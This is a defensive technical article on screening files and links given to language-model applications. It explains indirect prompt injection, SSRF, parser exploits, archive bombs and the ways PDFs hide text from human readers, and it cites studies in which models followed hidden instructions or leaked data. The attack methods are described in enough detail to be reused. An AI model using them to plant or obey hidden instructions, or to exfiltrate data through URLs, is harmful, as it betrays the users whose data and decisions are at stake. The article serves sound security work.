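# Screening documents and links sent to language models: hidden instructions, malicious files and server-side request forgery

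## What files and links do when they reach a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. People mostly use these models through applications such as chat windows, email assistants and programs that sort invoices. Many of these applications accept files and web links, often written by someone unknown to both the user and the company running the application. Screening means inspecting that material before the model receives it and limiting what the surrounding software may do with it. The new part of the subject concerns sentences in a document that change a model's behaviour. The rest is ordinary web security, because servers that open strangers' files and request strangers' links were a problem well before language models.

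Companies often place the inspection in an AI gateway, a server between an application and a language model that inspects, changes, blocks or logs requests and responses. Cloudflare describes its gateway as a proxy that every prompt and reply passes through. *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026), from Kubernetes, the open-source project for running software across many machines, uses the term more broadly for any network infrastructure that enforces policy on AI traffic. Such policies can include limiting how much text a customer can send or reading the full body of each request for signs of an attack.

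### One PDF and one link

Suppose an employee comparing suppliers uploads one supplier's PDF quotation to the company's assistant, pastes a link to that supplier's product page and asks for a summary of both. The supplier wrote the PDF and controls the page, and the employee has not read either carefully.

The browser sends the PDF to the application's server, which builds a request to the model. *PDF support*, Anthropic's guide for developers who send documents to its Claude models, lists three ways to include the file: as a long string of encoded characters, as the identifier of an earlier upload, or as a URL from which Anthropic downloads it. The choice affects what the gateway can inspect. An encoded file is present in the request, but a program must decode and open it before its text can be read. A request with an identifier doesn't contain the file, so the gateway can only have inspected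 it during the original upload.

A gateway that screens documents therefore needs extraction, which turns a file or web page into plain text for a model or detector. Before a request reaches the model, software from the gateway vendor NeuralTrust extracts the text from PDFs, runs character recognition on scanned pages and sends the result to its detectors.

The provider then opens the same file again. Anthropic gives the model an image of each page along with the page's extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs, but OpenAI extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files, so a chart in a slide deck never reaches the model. OpenRouter, an intermediary that forwards requests to many providers, can also parse the PDF itself, and it sends only the parsed text when the chosen model does not accept images. Two or three programs may therefore open the supplier's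 quotation, and they may not all extract the same words.

A link takes a less predictable route. If no component requests it, the model receives only the address and nothing of the page. A useful summary of the page needs a fetcher, meaning any component that requests a URL from a server. The gateway may be one, since NeuralTrust also sells an analyser that downloads and scans the content behind links in a prompt. The application's server may download the page and add it to the request, or the model may call a tool that does so. The provider can also be the fetcher. If a developer puts a link in the file_url field of OpenAI's interface, OpenAI downloads the content. Which machine fetches the URL matters because each is in a different network and can reach different resources. AI SDK's *Secure URL Fetching*, guidance for users of a toolkit for building AI applications, states that safeguards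 on a company's own server have no effect on a URL that the provider fetches.

### Data and instructions in one channel

However they arrive, the words of the quotation and the product page end up in the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from when it answers. The context also holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the employee's request. Software joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the parts deserve different levels of trust, yet the same layers of the model process all of them, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

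Older systems have also mixed commands with data. The old telephone network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a redesign that became standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name. Programmers can prevent this by having the database treat the field strictly as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and, unlike a database engine, does not separate instructions from data.

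The blurring also occurs when no attacker is involved. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes some text and then types a casual remark on the line below. All 20 models sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate significantly in 19 of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, which fell from 19% to 2%, and GPT-5.6-sol, which fell from 32% to 11.7%. The study measured confusion about where text came from and did not directly test whether models obey instructions in it, but it suggests that labelling the supplier's text as data will reduce the confusion but not eliminate it.

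Developers already label the parts of a context with role tags, which mark a passage as, say, the user's words or a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow these tags. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to a passage. In one case study, they tagged text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as the user's. The classifiers still identified it as reasoning, with 85% probability on average. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the planted text registered least as user speech and 70% where it registered most. Someone who supplies text to a model can't change its tag, but can choose wording that outweighs it.

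This weakness allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a document, web page or other content that a model reads, so that the model obeys the content's author instead of its user. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker doesn't need access to the AI system. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) extends the definition to agents that browse the web, which have the same weakness because they also mix trusted prompts with pages that anyone may have written.

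An injected instruction can look harmless. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, but one contained a sixth problem that only software extracting the PDF's text would find. Howard asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, for a worked answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when it was there, and both noted in their answers that the printed page did not show it. They did not act on odder additions, such as a request involving a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that an assistant can ignore a suspicious command and still accept a plausible addition to its task. A supplier might similarly hide an extra "requirement" for the summary in a document.

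Not every injection works. Gupta and Tembey gave 2,000 injected prompts to each of two open-weight models and judged that Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569, even though they had deliberately strengthened the set with attacks adapted to succeed. A detector that looks at documents can observe whether an instruction is present, but not whether a model follows it.

### Four dangers that need different checks

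The supplier's PDF might include a sentence directing the assistant to describe this offer as the cheapest. The danger here is text that instructs the model, and similar cases have occurred. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security company Barracuda found a hidden block in an invoice email. The block instructed the AI that summarised the email to add a false priority action changing a vendor's payment details. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a Connecticut litigant who put white text in court filings to tell any AI reviewer to side with him, and lost his electronic filing privileges. A check for this danger has to examine the extracted text, including any words that a person looking at the page would miss.

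A file can also attack the software that opens it, largely regardless of which model is used. Parsers and viewers are complicated, and a file that exploits a mistake in one may be able to read other files or run code. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a recent case in AI coding tools. In three of them (Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop), a web page saved inside a project folder could read the rest of the disk once the developer clicked on it. In the researchers' test, the page collected login keys and sent them out. A gateway is exposed in the same way, because the file can attack the scanner that opens the quotation to look for hidden instructions. Checking the extracted text more closely doesn't prevent this. The remedies are malware scanning, limits on file type and size, and a parser that runs in isolation.

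To request a page from a link, a fetcher first looks up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates it into a numeric address. The hostname's owner chooses that address. Most addresses lead to machines on the open internet, but the owner can also choose a non-public one. Non-public addresses include loopback addresses (the machine itself), private addresses (inside a company's network), link-local addresses (the machine's immediate network) and other reserved addresses. Outsiders cannot reach these addresses directly, but the company's own server often can. On a rented cloud machine, the link-local address 169.254.169.254 usually leads to the metadata service, which provides the machine's settings and often temporary credentials.

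A web server may also answer with a redirect, which tells the client to request a different URL. Sites often use redirects, mostly because pages move, but a hostile site can use one to send a fetcher from a harmless public address to a private one. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination its operator did not intend, usually one the attacker cannot reach directly. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, describes a service that fetches images from any URL a visitor supplies. If the visitor supplies an address on the company's intranet, the server returns the contents. Even if the server doesn't return them, an attacker can learn something from the status code or the response time.

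In the running example, the supplier would not see the summary, so a forged request would benefit the supplier only if the request itself triggered an action or its result leaked by another path. A malicious user of a public chatbot, by contrast, can read the answer directly. In both cases, the check must apply to the address the fetcher actually connects to, after DNS resolution and after each redirect.

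A URL can also carry data out, which is called URL-based exfiltration. Web addresses have room for arbitrary text, and the server that receives a request can record all of it. If a line in the PDF induces the model to write a link with a rival's prices encoded in it, and any component then requests that link, the supplier can read the prices in a server log. The destination may be an ordinary public website, which a rule against non-public addresses would not block. The user may not have to click anything. Smith cites EchoLeak, a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single email make the assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

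Scanning the typed prompt does not reliably stop these attacks. The employee typed an honest request for a summary. The supplier's instructions are in the encoded file or on a page that no component has fetched yet, and an exploit aimed at a parser is in the structure of the file and may contain no language at all. When the prompt is scanned, the link's destination still depends on later responses from DNS and the supplier's server, and the model has not yet written the URL that would carry prices out. A prompt scan may catch crude cases, such as a typed link straight to the metadata service. Adding forbidden phrases to the scan helps little because, as David C argues, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Microsoft's Prompt Shields treat attacks by the user and attacks in third-party documents as separate types, and look for document attacks in tool responses as well as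 in user input.

### Where files and links enter

The upload button and the text box are the visible entrances. An application with tools has several more.

| Entry point | What comes in | What opens or fetches it |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The supplier's PDF | Gateway, application or provider |
| Fields such as image_url and file_url | A link outside the typed text | Application, model server or provider |
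| Message history | Files and links from earlier turns | Any component that processes old messages again |
| Tool arguments | A URL that the model composed or copied from a document | The tool |
| Tool results | Pages, files and further links | Application or model; a later tool call may follow the links |
| Provider responses | The URL of a generated image or of a job's status | The application's server |

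INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of software flaws, concerns LMDeploy, a program for running models on one's own servers. LMDeploy checked the link in the image_url field against a list of private addresses but did not check again after a redirect. An outsider without an account could therefore use a redirect to send the model server to an internal address and get the contents back through the model.

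Message history is easier to overlook. Applications commonly resend earlier turns with each new question, so a quotation uploaded on Monday may still be in the context on Tuesday. Zuplo, another gateway maker, screens only the newest message by default. Zuplo's reason is that the newest message in an agent's loop is usually a tool result, and tool output is a main path for injection. This is sound as long as every earlier message passed through the same gateway when it was new. If a client assembles the history elsewhere, the operator has to change the default.

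Tool arguments deserve suspicion because the model fills them in, and something it has just read may influence what it writes. Many tools reach an agent through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools or data to AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that, according to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, these organisations had all fixed the same server-side request forgery (SSRF) weakness in their MCP servers.

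The last row of the table surprises people because they chose to trust the provider. Image and video services often return a URL instead of the finished file, and the application's server then downloads the file automatically. AI SDK's guidance treats that URL as untrusted, because a compromised provider, or anyone able to alter its reply, could point it at an internal address. The guidance treats URLs from logged-in users, models and documents the same way. A destination counts as trusted only when the application itself controls where the request can go.

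## How an uploaded file is opened, unpacked and converted to text

Several programs handle the supplier's quotation before a detector scores any sentence in it. A typical gateway checks the file's size, works out its type, unpacks it if it is an archive, extracts the text, runs optical character recognition (OCR) on scanned pages and puts tables and metadata into a consistent format. It then looks for injected instructions or personal data, and logs, masks or blocks what it finds.

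### From file to verdict

NeuralTrust's *Document analyzer* describes most of these steps for one commercial scanner. The scanner accepts files of up to 50 MB by default and rejects larger ones before parsing, so that one huge upload can't exhaust the gateway.

Next the gateway has to choose a parser. The sender chooses the filename, so its extension is weak evidence of the file's type. Security products therefore often read the signature, a characteristic run of bytes near the start of a file. Palo Alto Networks' *File Size and File Type Properties for Enterprise DLP* gives renamed extensions as the reason for doing so. MITRE ATT&CK's *Template Injection* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that a group called Tropic Trooper sent spreadsheets in the older XLS format with the modern XLSX extension. A signature alone can't identify a modern Word document, which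 is a ZIP archive full of XML files and starts like any other ZIP archive. A program has to look inside to tell them apart. The *Security Model* for Apache Tika, an open-source library that identifies files and extracts their text, warns that type detection is error-prone and that a crafted file can defeat it.

If the upload is an archive, NeuralTrust's scanner unpacks it and sends each inner file, including any nested archive, through the same steps. Limiting the upload size is not enough to stop an archive bomb, a file that unpacks to many times its size. ZIP's usual compression method can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so an archive just under 50 MB could unpack to nearly 50 GB, and nesting can multiply that again. A scanner also needs limits on the total unpacked size, the number of files and the depth of nesting, but NeuralTrust documents only the limit on upload size.

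Such limits create a gap if the scanner stops at the limit and lets the rest through. Google Workspace's *View DLP content and rule size limits* describes a data-loss prevention (DLP) service that checks files for confidential data. It scans 1,000 files within a ZIP archive and analyses the first 10 MB of a file's extracted text. The service is not an AI gateway, but the same trade-off applies. An attacker who knows those numbers could pad an archive with 1,000 harmless files so that another file goes unscanned. It is safer to refuse an archive that exceeds the limit.

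Text extraction differs by format. A Word file stores its paragraphs as text inside XML. A PDF mostly stores instructions for drawing characters at positions on a page, so the extractor has to reconstruct the words and their order. A scanned page contains only a picture and needs OCR. NeuralTrust lets administrators list the languages that OCR should try, or switch it off to save time. Some scanners apply OCR to only part of a file, such as the DLP scanner described in Zoho's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Policy and Classification Labels*, which reads images only on the first two pages of a PDF. If the supplier's scanned terms began on page three, a gateway with that rule would miss them, but a model that receives a picture of every page could read them.

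NeuralTrust's scanner then converts tables, form fields and metadata (such as a document's title and author) into a structured view, so that a detector can identify a number as part of a column of account numbers. Its detectors run on both this view and the plain text. One detects personal data, and the other is an injection classifier, a model trained to score how likely text is to contain a prompt injection. Administrators can set the classifier's sensitivity to Lenient, Balanced (the default), Enhanced or Strict. The stricter levels may also flag borderline content.

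The administrator also chooses whether to log, block or mask. Logging lets the file through and keeps a record, while blocking rejects the whole request. Masking redacts personal data before the model receives it, but NeuralTrust does not offer it for injections. That restriction makes sense because an instruction woven into a paragraph is harder to separate from the surrounding text than a card number is.

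### How other products divide the work

LiteLLM, another gateway, can send files to outside scanning services, and its behaviour depends on the service. With the one described in LiteLLM's *Prompt Security*, the gateway uploads the encoded file, receives a job number and checks repeatedly for the result for up to 30 seconds. The verdict is "allow", "block" or "modify". LiteLLM rejects files with a "modify" verdict by default, because the service may return extracted text instead of a rebuilt file, and plain text in place of a PDF is not a usable attachment.

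The example configuration runs this scan in parallel with the call to the model. This saves time, but the provider may have the whole file before the scan finishes. To keep bad files from reaching the model, an operator has to select the mode that scans first.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a screening service that applications and gateways can call. Model Armor extracts text from PDFs, Office files, CSV files and plain text, and checks it for injections, sensitive data and malicious links. Operators set a confidence threshold (high, medium and above, or low and above) and choose whether to record violations or block them. The service does not screen images embedded in files, which seems to include the page images of a scanned PDF, and it does not decode text in Base64 or similar encodings.

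Whether Model Armor scans documents depends on how a company connects to it. Its direct interface and its integration with Gemini Enterprise scan documents, but its other Google Cloud integrations scan only text. A company could therefore turn Model Armor on and still have no document scanning.

LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes a connection that has scanned documents since version 1.92.0, up to Model Armor's limit of 4 MB. The connection determines an attachment's format from its label, declared format or filename extension, and lets unsupported types such as images through unscanned. A PDF labelled as an image might therefore go unscanned, although the provider might refuse it because of the mismatch. A finding in a document always blocks the request, because Model Armor returns a list of findings but no cleaned copy.

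Azure's Prompt Shields accept documents only as strings of text, so the customer has to do the unpacking, extraction and OCR. For each string, they return a yes or no on whether they detected an attack. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an overview from the feature's preview period, gives a limit of five documents with a total of 10,000 characters, which is a few pages. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* splits longer prompts into chunks to fit the limit, which could split an instruction into two halves that each look harmless.

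| Scanner | What it takes | Documented limit | Response to a suspected injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Documents, images and archives | 50 MB by default | Log or block |
| LiteLLM with Prompt Security | Encoded documents and images | 30 seconds for the whole scan | Block; replace the file only if the operator allows it |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor | Encoded documents | 4 MB | Block |
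| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Text that the caller has extracted | 10,000 characters | Report it to the caller |

All of this comes from the vendors' own documentation, which describes how the products should behave but gives no measured detection rates for files. NeuralTrust, for instance, says its scanner detects payloads in metadata, image descriptions and "visual steganography" (data concealed in a picture), but publishes no test of how often it does.

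### Files that attack the parser

Extraction comes before detection, so a hostile file can do its damage before a classifier has scored a single word.

The classic attack on a parser is memory corruption. Many parsers, particularly for images and fonts, are written in C or C++, which do not automatically check whether data fits the space reserved for it. If a file lists an image as 100 bytes but supplies 10,000, a parser that doesn't check the size may write the excess over neighbouring memory. Often this just crashes the program, but a skilled attacker can choose the excess bytes so that the program runs the attacker's code.

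Languages that manage memory automatically prevent most of these errors, but programs written in them can still be made to run an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2025-64512 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in pdfminer.six, a Python library that extracts text from PDFs. (A CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.) The library loaded some of its data from pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. A PDF could name a different folder and filename for that data, and so direct the library to a malicious pickle file. The developers released a fix in November 2025, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026), it was incomplete, and an attacker who could place a pickle file where the application could reach it could still run code. A folder of earlier uploads might be such a place.

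In a path traversal attack, a filename containing sequences such as `../` can make a parser write outside its working folder. This can happen when the parser saves an attachment under the name the sender gave it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) reports a flaw of this type in Unstructured, a library that prepares documents for further processing. An attacker could use a malicious attachment in a saved email to write or overwrite arbitrary files on the machine. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, and version 0.18.18 fixes it.

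Attackers can also use traversal to read files. In 2026 Apache Tika fixed a flaw in its support for ISA-Tab, a format for describing laboratory studies. A filename inside an ISA-Tab dataset could point to a file outside the dataset's folder, and Tika would copy that file's contents into the extracted text. The attacker first had to get files into a folder that the application would parse. In an AI application, the stolen contents would then go to the model with the rest of the text, and a user could ask the model for them.

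Macros, the small programs inside some Office documents, are less of a threat to the gateway because a text extractor doesn't need to run them. They mostly endanger a person who later downloads the file and opens it in Office, or a conversion server that runs a full office program with macros switched on.

### How a PDF made its own parser read files

XML, the text format used inside Word files and many others, lets a document define an entity, a short name that the parser replaces with longer text. An external entity takes its text from a file or a web address. If a parser accepts external entities in untrusted documents, an attacker can choose which files or web addresses it reads, which is called an XML external entity (XXE) attack.

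In August 2025, the Tika project's advisory *CVE-2025-54988* (Allison, 2025) announced such a flaw, which Paras Jain and Yakov Shafranovich of Amazon had reported. The dangerous XML was in an XFA form, a kind of fillable form that a PDF can contain.

Suppose the gateway uses a vulnerable version of Tika and the supplier's PDF contains a malicious XFA form. Tika passes the form's XML to an XML parser, which tries to load whatever the XML's external entity points to. This could be a file of passwords on the gateway's disk or the address of an internal service. If it is an internal service, the document has caused a server-side request forgery without anyone submitting a link. The request could also go to the supplier's own server and carry data with it.

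The August advisory listed only Tika's PDF module as affected. In December a second advisory, Allison's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), expanded the list of affected packages. The attack entered through the PDF module, but the flaw and its fix were in Tika's core library. An operator who followed the first advisory and updated the module, but left the core at version 3.2.1 or earlier, could therefore have remained vulnerable for more than three months. The first advisory had also omitted the older 1.x releases, where the PDF parser belonged to a package with a different name.

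Some projects knew about the problem but could not update quickly. The Apache Sling project, which develops a web framework, said in its advisory that its starter package still used Tika 1.x because moving to 3.x could break existing applications.

### Documents that load images and templates

A document can also trigger requests through legitimate features. A Word file may refer to an image or template at a web address, and an office program fetches it when it opens the file. MITRE ATT&CK lists many espionage groups that have used remote templates to deliver malicious code. A scanner that inspects the file beforehand may find no macro or script, because the harmful part is still on the attacker's server. The reference can also make a Windows computer try to log in to that server, which can expose credentials. Disabling macros may not prevent this.

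A program that only reads the text inside a Word file does not need to follow these references. A gateway that first converts Office files to PDF is more exposed, because conversion usually involves a real office program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42591* (2026) concerns Gotenberg, a conversion service that had recently added protection against forged requests. The protection covered only addresses that Gotenberg's own code fetched, but Gotenberg passed Office files to LibreOffice, an open-source office suite, which fetched the embedded addresses itself. A test document produced three outgoing requests.

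Six weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55229* (2026) reported that a crafted Word file could still trigger requests from version 8.33.0 in its default configuration. The same mechanism could apparently also load images from the server's disk into the converted document. Checks on requested addresses, discussed in a later section, work only in programs that apply them, but a network block around the whole converter also covers requests its developers did not anticipate.

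### Defences and their costs

Antivirus software compares a file with known malware and looks for suspicious features. It is easy to add and catches common threats. OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Platform Guardrails for LLMs* advertises more than 30 antivirus engines running together and a detection rate of 99.2%, but readers can't judge from a sales page how hard the test files were. Each engine also has to parse the file, which adds code that a malicious file could exploit. An engine may also have nothing to recognise in a document that only refers to a remote template.

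Isolating the parser can limit the damage from an attack even when nothing has recognised it. Apache Tika's developers state that the library is not a security boundary. They advise operators to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parsing process, and to run that process in a sandbox with a restricted network, limited resources and as few privileges as possible. In practice, the parser runs in its own small environment, which receives one file and returns text. Without network access, it can't complete the outgoing requests in the Tika and Gotenberg examples. It can still read local files, so the environment should contain no passwords, access keys or other customers' documents.

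Running the parser in a separate process helps but is not enough by itself. Tika's server does this for every file, so a crash or an endless loop doesn't bring down the main application. But the process may still have the server's access to the disk and network unless the operator removes it. Isolation also takes extra time and computing power, and without network access, a harmless document with linked images will come out incomplete.

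Resource limits protect against archive bombs and files that take a long time to parse. Tika can restrict the time and memory used for each document, but it can't control everything its dependencies write to disk, so its developers recommend putting temporary files on a disk that can fill up without harming the machine. Any limit will occasionally reject a genuine file, such as a very long contract or a spreadsheet with years of transactions.

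Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software takes a document apart, discards macros, scripts, embedded objects and anything else its policy doesn't allow, and builds a new file from the remaining parts. OPSWAT sells this for more than 200 formats and promotes it as protection against both known and unknown malware, since it doesn't need to identify a threat to remove it. That reasoning is sound for active content, but the software must parse the potentially malicious original, so it needs isolation too. Rebuilding can also remove functions that users need. A spreadsheet may stop calculating without its macros, and a rebuilt contract will normally lose its valid digital signature.

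Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) doesn't remove ordinary text, because it rebuilds the file to preserve that text. If a price quotation contains a sentence telling the assistant to describe the offer as the cheapest, CDR treats the sentence as safe, like the price list, and keeps it in the clean file. Text extraction doesn't make content safe either. Tika's developers describe its output as untrusted because it can contain script links, spreadsheet formulas and fragments of web markup from the original. An application must therefore clean extracted text before showing it in a browser.

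### Files the scan does not cover

A gateway can't read an encrypted file without the password. Google Workspace does not check password-protected files for sensitive data or malware, and administrators decide whether to allow or block them. If a file is allowed through and the user types its password into the chat, a model with a tool that runs code may be able to open the file after the scan.

The scanner also cannot read a file that the request mentions only by an identifier. LiteLLM's Model Armor connection blocks these references by default, along with links to remote files. Blocking them can be impractical for companies whose applications rely on such references, so a separate setting allows them while other failures still block the request. A better approach is to scan each file as it passes through the gateway to the provider, and to accept only identifiers from those uploads. LiteLLM's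 *Batch API Guardrails* describes this for batch jobs, in which a customer uploads a file of many requests for the provider to run later. The gateway checks each request during the upload.

Even when a scan succeeds, the scanner may have approved different text from what the model receives, because two programs can read the same file differently. Security researchers call this a parser differential. Tika's developers say it doesn't identify files crafted to cause this, such as polyglots, which are valid in two formats at once. A parser differential can also arise by accident, when one program includes comments or speaker notes and another leaves them out. Hidden text, covered in the next section, exploits a related difference between what software and people read.

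The most direct remedy is to give the model the extracted text that passed the scan and discard the original file. The model then has no access to charts, layout or handwriting. If the application needs those, the gateway can convert each page to an image, run OCR on the images and send the same images to the model. This removes the difference between two PDF parsers, though OCR can still misread a word that the model reads correctly.

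### When scanning fails

When a scanner times out, loses its connection or receives a file it can't open, the gateway must either let the file through unscanned (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

When a scan can't be completed, the default response can vary within a single product. If a Prompt Security scan takes more than 30 seconds, LiteLLM forwards the original file by default, which it describes as prioritising availability. With Model Armor, LiteLLM blocks the request if the document is too large, doesn't decode or causes an error in the service. The gateway vendor TrueFoundry sets its own Model Armor connection to enforce findings but ignore errors. According to Broadcom's *How to Block Large File Uploads Exceeding CloudSOC Content Inspection Limits*, files too large for the company's inspection engine typically pass without a deep scan unless the customer adds a policy against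 them. An operator who has tested only working scans may not know whether a file will be forwarded or blocked when a scan fails.

The main argument for failing open is that a scanner outage would otherwise stop every upload. Random outages add little risk, because they are rare and few of the files that arrive during one will be hostile. But an attacker can cause a scan to fail by making a file too large, encrypting it or filling it with structures that take a long time to parse, and a gateway that fails open will then forward that file. An attacker could also exploit a gateway that fails closed, though less seriously, by flooding the scanner with slow files to block everyone else's uploads. Limiting how much each user can submit reduces that risk.

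The response to a failure should therefore depend on its cause. If the file caused it, through its size, encryption or damaged encoding, the gateway should block the file, and the sender can usually supply a better copy. If the scanning service is down for everyone, the choice depends on what the application can do. An assistant that summarises public brochures and has no tools could reasonably continue without the scan. One that can read private email and send messages should either stop accepting files or lose those abilities until the scanner is back. A timeout could have either cause, so the cautious course is to retry once and, if that fails, treat it as a problem with the file.

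Operators can test how their systems handle these failures before an attacker causes one. Apache Tika supplies a mock parser that can, on command, loop forever, run out of memory or produce enormous output.

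## How a document carries instructions its reader cannot see

Even if the employee comparing suppliers reads every page of the supplier's PDF, the assistant may receive a sentence that appears on none of them. The employee sees the rendering (the file as a program draws it), while the model often receives only the extracted text. Document formats store a page's appearance and the text behind it in partly separate places, and usually nothing forces the two to match. Hidden text is text that extraction returns but a person looking at the rendered page does not see.

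### How a PDF draws text

A PDF page contains a list of drawing instructions called a content stream. To print the word "Total", the stream selects a font and size, sets a colour, moves to a pair of coordinates and draws five character codes. Each code selects a glyph, the shape of a letter, from the font. The stream can draw words in any order, since the coordinates determine where they appear.

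A viewer carries out all these instructions. A text extractor only has to recover the characters, so that people can search the document, copy from it or have it read aloud. A simple extractor converts the character codes to letters and discards the rest, so its output can include text that readers can't see because it is white, microscopic or beyond the edge of the page.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built 25 one-page PDFs, each using a different technique to make the text a program extracts differ from the page it displays. They ran the files through ten programs that do both and compared each program's extracted text with the page it displayed. The two differed on some files in every program, from 9 of the 25 in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in Pdfium, the PDF engine in the Chrome browser.

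| Technique | What a person sees | Programs, out of ten, whose text differed from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero font size | Nothing noticeable | 10 |
| Invisible render mode | Nothing | 9 |
| Letters used only as a clipping path | Nothing | 9 |
| A layer that is switched off | Nothing | 6 |
| Coordinates off the page | Nothing | 3 |
| A false character table in the font | Normal text with a different meaning | 7 |
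| Columns stored in another order | All the words, in their proper places | 6 |
| Replacement text attached to a passage | Normal text with a different meaning | 5 |

### Text that leaves no mark on the page

The text rendering mode in a PDF determines whether the viewer fills in the letters, outlines them or does both. In mode 3 the viewer does neither, so the text is invisible. Scanning software uses this mode legitimately, laying text over the picture of a page to make the scan searchable. A gateway that deleted all text in mode 3 would therefore remove the searchable text from many ordinary scans.

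A clipping path in a PDF acts like a stencil, so later drawing shows only inside it. If the path has zero area, text drawn after it doesn't appear. A PDF can also use the letters themselves as the clipping path and then draw nothing through it, which leaves them invisible. In both cases the character codes stay in the content stream.

An attacker can hide text by making it white or tiny, without knowing anything about the file format. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) describes white one-point text in the corner of a paper's last page. The text remained after conversion to Markdown, a simple text format often used to give documents to models. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested several tools for the same weakness. The PyMuPDF library and ChatGPT both passed on white and tiny text. Mistral OCR did so when it received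 the PDF but not when it received a picture of the page. A product with "OCR" in its name may therefore still read a PDF's internal text.

A scanner can miss off-page text, just as a human reader can. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found that the common extractor pdftotext drops text outside the page's outer boundary and text in switched-off layers, but that both kinds still reached ChatGPT. A gateway that relied on pdftotext would have approved the file without checking the instruction. Which techniques work can change as providers update their software. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.4 picked up off-page and near-zero text and GPT-5.5 did not, although 18 of the 25 techniques still worked on the newer model.

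### Fonts and labels that change the words

A font file can alter what a visible word means to a computer. In the TrueType format, the position of a glyph in the font equals the character's code plus an offset stored in a table:

glyph position = code + offset

In an example from *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a font finds the shape for the letter "a" by adding an offset of 100 to the letter's code, 97, which gives position 197. The digit "3" has code 51. If someone changes its offset to 146, it also leads to position 197, and every "3" in that font looks like an "a" to the reader, while a program that reads the codes still gets "3". With enough such changes, a line that looks like a copyright notice can be an instruction to the model.

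PDFs have two further mechanisms with a similar effect. The ToUnicode table specifies which character an extractor should return for each code, regardless of the glyph that the font draws. The ActualText attribute supplies replacement text for a whole passage, so a page can display "SAFE" while an extractor returns "FRAUD". Both have legitimate uses, including search and access for blind readers. Liu and Ming also tested six tools that prepare documents for language models. All six returned the false ToUnicode text, but none returned the ActualText.

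A check for white or tiny letters can't catch these substitutions, because every letter on the page is visible. OCR on an image of the page returns the text a person reads. The same is true when a PDF stores its columns in an unusual order. In a quotation, the extracted text could then match a price to the wrong product without any words being added.

These tricks are older than the current language models. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) used altered fonts against three kinds of online service that extracted text from PDFs. Authors could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by planting that reviewer's favourite terms, an attack the researchers demonstrated on a reconstruction of one conference's assignment system. Students could get plagiarised work past the checker Turnitin by storing gibberish that the font displayed as the copied text. Markwood and colleagues also submitted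 five masked papers to search engines, and report that Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo listed them under their concealed text, while Google did not.

With language models, hidden text could also be a command. In March 2023, a researcher put hidden text on a personal web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to repeat false information. Murray credits this to Riedl, while *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) credits Arvind Narayanan. Job applicants soon tried white text in their CVs.

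Xiong and colleagues tested altered fonts on six older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A hidden prompt that steered the answer towards a corporate slogan succeeded in 70% of tests with PDFs and 47% with web pages. They also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and hid requests to email out details from the user's chat. A direct request for social security numbers never worked, but one disguised as a backup worked in 20% of 60 chats. None of 60 antivirus products flagged the fonts, which contain no malicious code.

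### How much reaches commercial models

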